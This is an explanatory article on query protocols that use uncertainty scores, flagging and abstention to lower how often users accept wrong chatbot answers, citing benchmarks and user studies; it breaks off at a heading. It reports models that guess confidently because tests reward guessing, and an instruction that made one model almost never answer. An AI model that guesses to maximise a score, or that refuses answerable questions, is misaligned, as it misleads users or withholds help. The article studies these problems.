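# Query protocols that use uncertainty to cut the risk of accepting wrong AI answers without costing users time

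## Wrong answers, and how often people accept them

A query protocol is a fixed procedure for asking a language model a question, scoring how uncertain the answer is, and deciding what to do with it. The user may get the answer unchanged, with a warning, after a second check, or not at all. Such procedures are needed because large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) produce false answers in the same fluent prose as true ones. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

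In a hypothetical case, someone planning two days in Paris asks a chatbot which day the Louvre closes. The chatbot says Monday, like other big museums in the city. The answer is easy to believe because the Musée d'Orsay does close on Mondays, but the Louvre closes on Tuesdays. The traveller plans to visit on Tuesday and arrives to find it closed. Checking the museum's website would have taken a minute, but most questions of this kind get a right answer, so checking usually makes no difference and people stop doing it.

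What the traveller did is unverified use: ask once, read the answer, and act on it without an outside check. It is the baseline that any protocol has to beat, and the quantity to compare is the effective risk, meaning the share of all questions on which the user accepts a wrong answer. It is a product of two factors:

effective risk = P(the model gives a wrong answer) × P(the user accepts the answer, given that it is wrong)

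Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 wrongly and the user accepts 8 of those 10 answers. The effective risk is 8%, and halving either factor brings it down to 4%. (The effective risk under unverified use divided by the effective risk under a protocol is the protocol's reduction factor.)

A protocol can reduce how many wrong answers users see by letting the model decline to answer (abstention) or by rechecking doubtful answers first. It can reduce how often users accept wrong answers by telling them which ones to look up. Either way, it needs an uncertainty score, a number for each answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. It also has to limit the time users spend, including time spent finding answers elsewhere when the model gives none, because a protocol that withheld every answer would have an effective risk of zero but nobody would use it.

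Reducing the model's error rate can also raise the share of its errors that users accept. A filter that removes absurd errors but leaves plausible ones will probably have this effect. So it isn't safe to measure only the model's error rate before and after filtering and assume that users' acceptance rate stayed the same.

### How often models are wrong

A plain accuracy score treats a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same way, since neither is correct, but they affect effective risk very differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates them. A language model generated the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero (Artificial Analysis,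 2025). The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers.

In the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which means it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has lower accuracy but the best net score, 54. It answers only about 5% of questions wrongly, but it leaves more than a third unanswered or partly answered.

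Developers also publish similar figures. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. These results come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card, the report Anthropic issued alongside the model.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained, unsure or partial |
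| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% |

(The figures with "about" come from arithmetic on rounded scores and may be off by a point, which is why one row adds up to 101.)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, so it leaves out the questions the model got right. Fable 5.1's rate is roughly 69%, though the model is wrong on only about 22% of questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October edition, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. Together, these two facts imply that it got fewer than half the questions right. A model may have a low rate because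 it often declines to answer, rather than because it knows more.

Scores on the test have risen fast. When it came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The current score of 54 is on a harder set. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer for someone who never checks its answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score barely changes, but someone who never checks receives more wrong answers.

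These percentages do not measure how likely a chatbot is to be wrong about the Louvre. Test builders look for hard questions because they want to separate good models from better ones. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Anthropic also ran 100Q-Hard without web search, which chatbots in daily use can often rely on.

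Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or whole responses. The only figures on hand for everyday use are secondhand and cover an older model, GPT-5.2. The news site AIgazine reported that, in OpenAI's tests on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because each response contains many claims. An AI model with web access did the grading, so any mistakes it made affect both figures.

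So the first factor can range from a few percent to over a quarter, depending mostly on what people ask. To know it, a designer has to measure it on questions from the protocol's own users.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

To measure how often people accept wrong answers, an experimenter has to know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments. Participants solved seven items adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong but a little thought gives the right one. They could consult or ignore a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some items and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident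 rationale.

The first experiment had 359 people in a laboratory, 238 of them with access to the chatbot. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the items. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. They rejected about one wrong answer in five and about one right answer in fourteen, which shows some ability to tell them apart, but not much.

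People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right where it was accurate and 31.5% where it was faulty, even though these figures include all the puzzles on which they never opened it. They were still more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% in the group without a chatbot, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty items rose. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

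The 79.8% figure is a reasonable first guess for factual questions, but it seems unwise to treat it as a constant. It may overstate the problem, because the planted error was always the answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants who "followed" the chatbot would therefore have reached the same wrong answer without it. The figure may also understate the problem, because a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, while the traveller asking about the Louvre can check it only against a vague sense of what museums do.

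The figure does hold up fairly well across the other two experiments. In the second, participants followed 74.6% of the faulty advice they received with no time limit and 72.3% with thirty seconds per item. In the third, without any special inducement, they followed 80.0%. The third experiment also tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight after each item whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and they followed correct advice slightly more often as well. So people can do better when they have a reason to and get feedback. They still accepted well over half of the wrong answers, and outside a laboratory nobody tells a user seconds later that the answer was wrong. (Because the pay and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their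 effects.)

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong AI answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people complete a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with a chatbot whose replies contained planted misinformation, and logged their clicks, scrolling and copying. The people who let more errors through tended to skip the task description and paste whole sections at once. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but then accepted the misinformation anyway, so asking the same model again in the same conversation evidently didn't work for them as a check.

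Follow rates don't show whether people would have left a question unanswered without AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could get AI advice became less willing to leave questions unanswered, although most of the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. This matters when counting effective risk because some of the wrong answers users accept replace an "I don't know" rather than a better answer of their own.

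The following estimates are rough because they multiply figures from different studies. If users accepted four in five wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on about 18% of AA-Omniscience questions with Fable 5.1 and about 4% with Gemini 4 Carbon, though Gemini 4 Carbon would leave them many more questions to look up elsewhere. For replies like those in the GPT-5.2 test, the figure would be a little under 5%.

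### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively, and 11% said they never do. The respondents were probably warier than most people, since the researchers recruited through their university and LinkedIn, and 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations. Even so, some who said they always verify also reported accepting the model's summaries without checking them.

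Other surveys are much less encouraging. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. According to The Brussels Times, a 2026 UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers found that 26% of users click on the sources a chatbot offers, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. In the same survey, 37% did not realise that AI can make errors.

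The 38% who say they always verify and the 26% who say they click the chatbot's links come from surveys that asked different people different questions, so the gap between them isn't evidence of dishonesty. A careful user may well check an answer without using the links. Both surveys relied on self-reports, whereas Shaw and Nave and Liu and colleagues observed what people did, so their studies deserve more weight in estimating effective risk. Both studies found that people accepted a lot of wrong answers.

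The most informative group may be the 51% who check selectively. A quarter of the respondents in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said that they decide by how serious a mistake would be for them, which is sensible. Others go by whether the answer looks odd. One checks only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another follows gut instinct. In effect, these people already use a query protocol, with their own sense of strangeness as the uncertainty score. They have good reason not to check everything. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* and describe auditing a model's output as labour that starts again with each new failure. Checking only some answers is the right way to use limited time, but a sense of strangeness is a poor guide to which ones, because a fluent wrong answer (the Louvre closing on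 a Monday, say) doesn't look strange.

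## How large a reduction is possible within a fixed amount of user time

A protocol can flag every answer whose computed uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, instead of relying on the user to sense that an answer is strange. How much this helps depends on error recall (r), which is the fraction of wrong answers that the protocol flags, and on the probability that a user accepts a wrong answer without a flag (a₀) or with one (a₁).

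### The reduction factor

Under unverified use no answer has a flag, so users accept a share a₀ of the wrong ones. Under the protocol, a share 1 − r of the wrong answers still arrives without a flag, and users accept a₀ of these. They accept a₁ of the rest. If the flags leave a₀ where it was, then

reduction factor = a₀ / [(1 − r) × a₀ + r × a₁]

The model's error rate appears in both effective risks, so it cancels out of their ratio. A protocol with a given recall therefore cuts the risk by the same factor for a good model as for a bad one, although catching each error takes more of the user's time when errors are rare.

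In an invented example, an AI gives 80 wrong answers, and users without a protocol accept 64 of them (a₀ = 0.8), which is close to the rate Shaw and Nave observed. Suppose a protocol flags 70% of the wrong answers (r = 0.7) and users accept 40% of those it flags (a₁ = 0.4). On average, users then accept 22.4 of the 56 flagged wrong answers and 19.2 of the 24 missed ones, or 41.6 in all, so the reduction factor is only about 1.5. A perfect detector would raise it only to 2, because users would still accept 40% of the wrong answers it flagged.

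An a₁ of 0.4 is plausible for a blunt warning. In one experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), a red "FALSE" stamp on false news headlines cut the share that participants would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%. The same proportional drop would reduce 0.8 to 0.43. A subtler warning in the other experiment, a note that fact-checkers disputed the story, had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of false headlines that people rated accurate from 22.0% to 18.7%. The same proportional drop would leave a₁ at 0.68 and the reduction factor at 1.1. These figures are only rough guides because the experiments tested news headlines, not chatbot answers.

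After a warning, the user still has to check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such advisors, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and notes that people may check an answer and still miss the error. So a₁ stays above zero even among users who take every flag seriously.

Withholding the flagged answers sets a₁ to zero, which simplifies the formula to 1 / (1 − r). In the example, users then accept only 19.2 wrong answers, all of them unflagged, and the reduction factor rises from 1.5 to 3.3. A tenfold reduction then requires r = 0.9, which leaves 8 wrong answers unflagged, of which users accept 6.4.

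Such high recall is hard to achieve. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that pooled reviews by several AI models caught only 56.7% of the errors planted in AI-generated code and analysis, as counted by an automated matcher. At that recall, withholding every flagged answer would cut the effective risk by a factor of 2.3 at most.

### When the absence of a flag reassures

The formula assumes that users treat unflagged answers as they treated all answers before flagging. They will probably trust unflagged answers more, and on average they should. If the protocol in the example flags 100 answers, 24 of the other 900 are wrong, which is less than 3%, compared with 8% before. But the extra trust also applies to those 24 wrong answers. If a₀ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, users accept 22.8 of them, and the reduction factor under withholding falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

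Pennycook and colleagues also measured this effect. Participants would consider sharing 36.2% of unstamped false headlines when other false headlines were stamped "FALSE", compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps. The share of unstamped false headlines they rated accurate rose only from 22.0% to 22.9%. Scaling a₀ by the same proportions gives a reduction factor of 2.7 using the sharing figures or 3.2 using the accuracy ratings, so 2.8 is toward the pessimistic end.

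Detection tools for images offer a closer parallel. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video game visuals, some with the help of an AI's verdict. When the AI missed a defect, the people it assisted were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. Those who also got detailed information about defects did as well as those working alone. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a similar pattern in breast screening, where readers with detection software miss more cancers when the software fails.

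In the headline experiment, adding "TRUE" stamps to verified stories removed the effect, since readers could then see that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. This remedy probably wouldn't work in a protocol that scores every answer, because a missing flag there is evidence that the answer is right, though users may think it is stronger evidence than it is.

### What a tenfold cut demands of the score

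A protocol can catch every wrong answer by flagging everything, but to flag 90% of the wrong answers without flagging many right ones, it needs an uncertainty score that separates the two groups well. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score assigned at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

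We can find the AUROC that a tenfold cut requires by assuming that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with the same spread but different centres. If the centres are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the example, a protocol that flags 100 answers and catches 72 of the 80 wrong ones can flag only 28 of the 920 right ones, or 3.0%. Its threshold must therefore be 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the wrong answers and 1.87 above the centre of the right ones, which requires a d of about 3.16 and an AUROC of about 0.99. If the protocol may flag 300 answers, 228 of them can be right, and an AUROC of about 0.92 is enough to catch the same 72 wrong ones.

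| Flagged share | AUROC needed for a 3.3-fold cut (r = 0.7) | AUROC needed for a tenfold cut (r = 0.9) | Right answers flagged per 1,000 questions (r = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 128 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 228 |

(All figures assume an 8% error rate and that the protocol withholds whatever it flags.)

For comparison, *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a hallucination detector for the language model LLaDA. It caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three question-answering benchmarks, with a false-alarm rate of up to 30%. Under the bell-curve assumption, these rates correspond to AUROCs between about 0.75 and 0.9. If 8% of answers were wrong, the detector would flag up to a third of all answers, and withholding those would cut effective risk by a factor of 2.9 on the hardest benchmark and 8.3 on the easiest.

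Real scores don't have to follow bell curves, and the most likely departure makes the possible reduction smaller. A score may barely detect some kinds of error even if it works well on the rest. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a detector of made-up figures in financial text that caught 98.9% of the overt cases, with false alarms on 13.0% of the clean ones. The same detector missed 46.6% of another kind of error, amounts such as "3.3 billion" that the source didn't support. These rates come from a check on only 50 samples. If a model's wrong answers were split evenly between the two kinds, overall recall would be 76%, and even a detector that caught every overt case could not get the reduction factor above 4.3. A designer should therefore measure recall for each common type of error as well as overall AUROC.

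### The time budget

User time is all the time a person spends per question, including waiting, reading, checking, and finding an answer elsewhere when the protocol withholds one. Unverified use involves no checking, so every check the protocol requires adds to the total. A 90-second check on 10% of questions adds an average of 9 seconds per question, or two and a half hours over the 1,000 questions in the example. Flagging 30% of answers for checking adds 27 seconds per question. With a weaker score, the protocol must flag more answers to achieve the same reduction, which takes more user time.

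Withholding an answer also takes users time, because they then have to look elsewhere, which may take as long as checking a flagged answer. Suppose that 5% of the answers users find on their own are wrong and that they accept them all. With 100 withheld answers, this adds 5 accepted errors to the 19.2 and lowers the reduction factor from 3.3 to 2.6. With the 300 withheld answers of the protocol that aimed for a tenfold cut, it adds 15 errors to the 6.4 and lowers the factor from 10 to 3. So heavy withholding can achieve a tenfold cut only if users have a very reliable source to turn to.

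Many of the checks will be wasted on false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flags from an automatic verifier found that 284 marked true hallucinations, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. At 90 seconds per flag, a user would spend nearly six hours checking the verifier's mistakes.

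The waste grows as models improve. The protocol that flags 300 answers to catch 72 errors takes a little over six minutes of checking per error caught. If a better model makes only 20 errors and the detector keeps its recall and false-alarm rate, the protocol flags about 261 answers to catch 18 errors, and checking takes almost 22 minutes per error caught. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that verify citations, similarly concludes that checking with language models is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a human reviewer later filters out the false alarms.

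A protocol can take no extra user time if the machine runs the checks, users spend less time reading, or users redirect time from checks they already make. These methods can be combined, but each has a drawback.

Machine checks take no effort from the user, but they can make the user wait. One way to limit the wait is to run checks in parallel. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), asking a model the same question several times in parallel and taking the majority answer takes roughly as long as asking once. Another way is to have the model decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve the problem itself or hand it to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. On maths problems, one of their models used about 151 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to decide, which should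 add only a second or two at ordinary speeds.

Stopping early can even save time. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for AI agents that answer clinical questions by querying a hospital database. When GPT-4o made up an answer to a question that the database could not answer, it took 3.35 steps on average, compared with 2.12 when it correctly refused. Sentinel halted runs that looked hopeless, which cut the agents' steps by 13–28% in the setting where mistakes were penalized least, with little or no loss of reliability.

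How much waiting is acceptable depends on what users' time is worth. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) puts a price on mistakes, waiting and unanswered questions to compare models on one scale. On difficult maths problems, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting was free. When waiting was priced at $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. A protocol that runs three checks one after another also adds waiting, so it may be worth using only when mistakes are expensive.

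Shorter replies can free enough time for a modest amount of checking. If people spend 40 seconds reading an average reply and a shorter one saves 9 seconds, they can do a 90-second check on 10% of questions without spending more time overall. This only works if the shorter reply still contains what they need, since a follow-up question would use up the time saved.

The last option is to redirect the time people already spend on checks. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts about AI legal advice and found that 9.8% described putting a question to several models and comparing the replies. About 20% described taking the AI's reply to Reddit for a second opinion, though that figure is surely inflated because the posts came from Reddit. One of the graduate students Viana and colleagues interviewed also opened several models at once to compare them. A protocol could do that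 comparison automatically and save users the time.

But a designer who counts this saving has to use a different baseline, because people who check already accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose that a user in the example spends 90 seconds on each of 100 answers picked at random and that a check always reveals an error. The user finds 8 of the 80 wrong answers and accepts 57.6 of the other 72. If the user spends the same time on 100 flagged answers instead, with r at 0.7, accepted errors fall to 19.2, a threefold reduction. The reduction would be smaller for a user who already chose which answers to check better than at random.

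The reduction also depends on how the user spends the 90 seconds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses how someone with limited time can decide whether to accept a model's claim by questioning it and checking the details. Each additional check lowers the upper bound on the probability of accepting a false claim, but also the lower bound on the probability of accepting a true one, so a review can be too long as well as too short. In the same time, several small checks can meet targets for both probabilities when a single check of the whole claim cannot, provided each small check is easy enough. No one has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

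### When to release an answer

The time budget limits how many answers a protocol can withhold, but it doesn't settle which ones. The standard rule goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, who worked it out for pattern recognition. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss if the user acts on it and it is wrong, and c the cost of withholding it. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p) × L on average and withholding it costs c, so the protocol should release the answer when

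p > 1 − c/L

The effort of checking an answer and the harm from a wrong one can both be measured in minutes. For the traveller asking about the Louvre, looking up the opening hours takes one minute, and a wasted trip might take 100. The protocol should release the answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Someone asking the same question to settle an argument over dinner might lose two minutes to a wrong answer, so the threshold for them is 50%. (Users reject some wrong answers by themselves, so the exact thresholds are somewhat lower.) The model and the question are the same in both cases, so an uncertainty score cannot set the threshold unless someone also supplies the stakes.

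One of the selective checkers in the survey by Ryser and colleagues weighed L against a rough guess at p in much this way. This person was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed more illogical.

An organisation can do the same in money. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a mistake in an AI-written medical note probably costs a hospital more than $100, and that a minute of waiting costs about $1. If withholding a note means five minutes of extra work, the threshold is at least 95%. L can be uncertain, however. They describe the cost of a wrong diagnosis as about $1,000, but their own calculation from malpractice payouts gives $333. If withholding costs $5, these figures imply thresholds of 99.5% and 98.5%, and the lower threshold allows three times the chance of error. Payouts measure what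 an error costs the doctor, and the patient's loss may be far larger.

Song and colleagues applied Chow's rule to their database agents. A correct answer earned one point, withholding an answer to an answerable question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The rule then says to release an answer when p is at least λ/(1 + λ), which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for λ of 1, 4 and 9. (It is the same formula as above, with c equal to the one point forgone and L equal to 1 + λ.)

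At the lowest stakes, the accuracy of GPT-4o's released answers rose from 54% to 69%, while coverage (the share of questions for which the system released an answer) fell from 84% to 55%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 17%, a 2.3-fold reduction. The system was fairly selective, since about three-quarters of the additional answers it withheld were wrong, but it left nearly half of the questions unanswered. At the higher stakes, it released almost nothing and scored about the same as a system that refuses every question. GPT-4o was the strongest of the five models tested, and newer models would probably clear the thresholds more often.

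Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed this, and found that separate thresholds for different classes did better on remote-sensing images when the estimated probabilities contained errors. To make p more accurate, Song and colleagues adjusted their estimates using questions with known answers before they applied the rule. Telling a model the threshold does not replace this adjustment. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores factual answers so that a model does best by answering only when p exceeds a stated threshold, but notes that this incentive does not ensure that the model knows p.

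The estimate of p does not have to be precise everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a designer can concentrate on getting p right near the threshold.

If no one can estimate L, the time budget can set the threshold instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form whether the designer fixes the penalty for withholding an answer, the highest acceptable error rate among released answers (the selective risk), or the lowest acceptable share of answers released (the coverage). In each case, the system withholds answers whose risk is above some cut-off. If looking up a withheld answer takes 90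 seconds, an average budget of 9 seconds per question lets the protocol withhold the riskiest 10%. Where stakes differ between questions, the riskiest answers are those with the highest (1 − p) × L, which may include some that are very likely to be right.

Stricter error guarantees quickly use up the time available to users. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) required the error limit to hold within each group of questions, such as the hard ones, instead of only on average. In their two main tests, this lowered coverage, the share of questions the model answers, by 22 and 37 percentage points. If users spent 90 seconds looking up each question the model no longer answered, the stricter guarantee would add 20 to 33 seconds per question, averaged over all questions.

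## Wording the request so that the model can decline to answer

The easiest way to screen out doubtful answers is to tell the model to withhold them. Users can put this instruction in the settings of many chatbots, and developers can put it in the system prompt, which the software sends with every question. Either way, it only has to be written once.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models score plain accuracy, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring the best response is never to abstain, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. They argue that developers who want high scores on such tests end up with models that guess.

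Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

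The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose to 21.8%, and its wrong answers to 76.7%. A sentence or two can therefore more than triple the number of wrong answers. Anyone who already has a standing instruction may want to check it for phrases like "always give your best answer".

### Stating what a wrong answer costs

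*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes putting the scoring rule into the question. The suggested text begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the scoring. A mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. This is Chow's rule written as an instruction, because the model maximizes its expected score by answering only if its probability of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. Giving t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer produces the same threshold without a penalty.

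Kalai and colleagues tested the version without penalties on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a threshold of 0.5 improved the net score of all four. GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22, while Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 43, gained only 3 points. The models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

However, they did not decline often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored worse than if they had declined every question, which means that more than 25% of their answers were wrong at the first threshold and more than 10% at the second. A model told to answer only when it is 90% sure will answer less often, but its answers may be right much less than 90% of the time, so a designer has to measure how accurate they are at each threshold.

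### Rewards for abstaining

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt that contains a scoring rule, an instruction to state confidence in the answer, and five short principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so p must be above 0.7. The prompt takes one call to the model, as an ordinary question does.

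The test compared the prompt with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Model | Instruction | Answered | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | none | 97% | 45% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | plain "I don't know" | 29% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | none | 100% | 56% | 44% |
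| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | plain "I don't know" | 70% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 48% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 96% | 31% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | plain "I don't know" | 0.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 22% | 23% |

(All figures are shares of all questions. The last two columns come from multiplying published rates, so some rows are off by a point.)

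I-CALM cut wrong answers by a factor of 2 to 2.9. The effect of the plain instruction varied by model. It made Llama practically useless and halved the number of right answers from GPT-5 mini, but on Gemini it worked as well as the longer I-CALM prompt. None of the three models met the 70% threshold under I-CALM, since 32% to 52% of the answers they gave were wrong.

Zong and colleagues also removed the elements one at a time with GPT-5 mini. Removing the payoffs raised wrong answers from 20% to about 33% of all questions, and removing the principles raised them to about 29%. Without the request for confidence, the model became far too cautious and answered 25% of questions. Asking for confidence evidently changes when a model declines, which is a separate matter from how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

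The size of the penalty for a wrong answer hardly mattered. When Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 point to 100, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong, even though the rule now required more than 99% certainty. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 lowered the error rate to about 29%, with a wide margin of error. Kalai and colleagues also compared penalties with rewards, in a small test, and saw little difference. Rewarding abstention therefore seems the safer wording, since it did at least as well as a penalty in both studies.

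On questions this hard, the gain requires a lot of user time. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini left about 41 more questions in 100 unanswered than with no instruction. If users spend 90 seconds looking up each unanswered question, that adds about 37 seconds per question on average. The model should abstain far less often on everyday questions, but PopQA can't be used to estimate how often.

### Checking the facts an answer needs

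A single confidence score for a whole answer can hide a fact the model is unsure of. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) describes Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that splits the judgement into three calls. In the first, the model lists the facts it needs to answer the question. In the second, it rates its confidence in each fact from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.9, the model uses the third call to answer from the facts that passed. Otherwise, it abstains.

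The test ran eleven models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on TruthfulQA's 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When the models simply reasoned before answering, they got 13.1% of the questions wrong on average. With Chain-of-Self-Questioning, they got 8.9% wrong and answered 87.6%. All eleven improved, but the average error rate fell only 1.5-fold, and the user has to wait for three calls in a row.

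Right answers fell from 86.9% of questions to about 78.6%, so the method gave up two right answers for each wrong one it removed. The models would have correctly answered about 69% of the questions they declined. For GPT-5 mini with I-CALM, that share was only about 20%. Much of this gap arises because the tests differ in difficulty. GPT-5 mini gets more than half of PopQA wrong, so even random abstentions would often avoid a wrong answer, whereas on TruthfulQA they would discard a right answer 87% of the time. As with flags, the share of abstentions that discard right answers grows as models improve.

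Averaging the ratings can also hide doubt about the fact that matters. Suppose a model asked which day the Louvre closes rates the museum being in Paris 1.0, its closing one day a week 1.0, and that day being Monday 0.7. The average is 0.9, so the question passes, although the only fact that matters is the doubtful one. Şenol also tested a variant that averages only the ratings of facts that a correct answer requires. It answered 88.6% of questions and got 9.2% wrong, almost the same result, so the weakness seems to have done little harm on this test.

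Changing the threshold had little effect below 0.9. At 0.5 the models answered 94.5% of the questions and got 10.9% wrong, and at 0.8 they answered 93.7% and got 10.5% wrong. This is probably because models rarely give their own knowledge a low rating.

### Models trained to abstain

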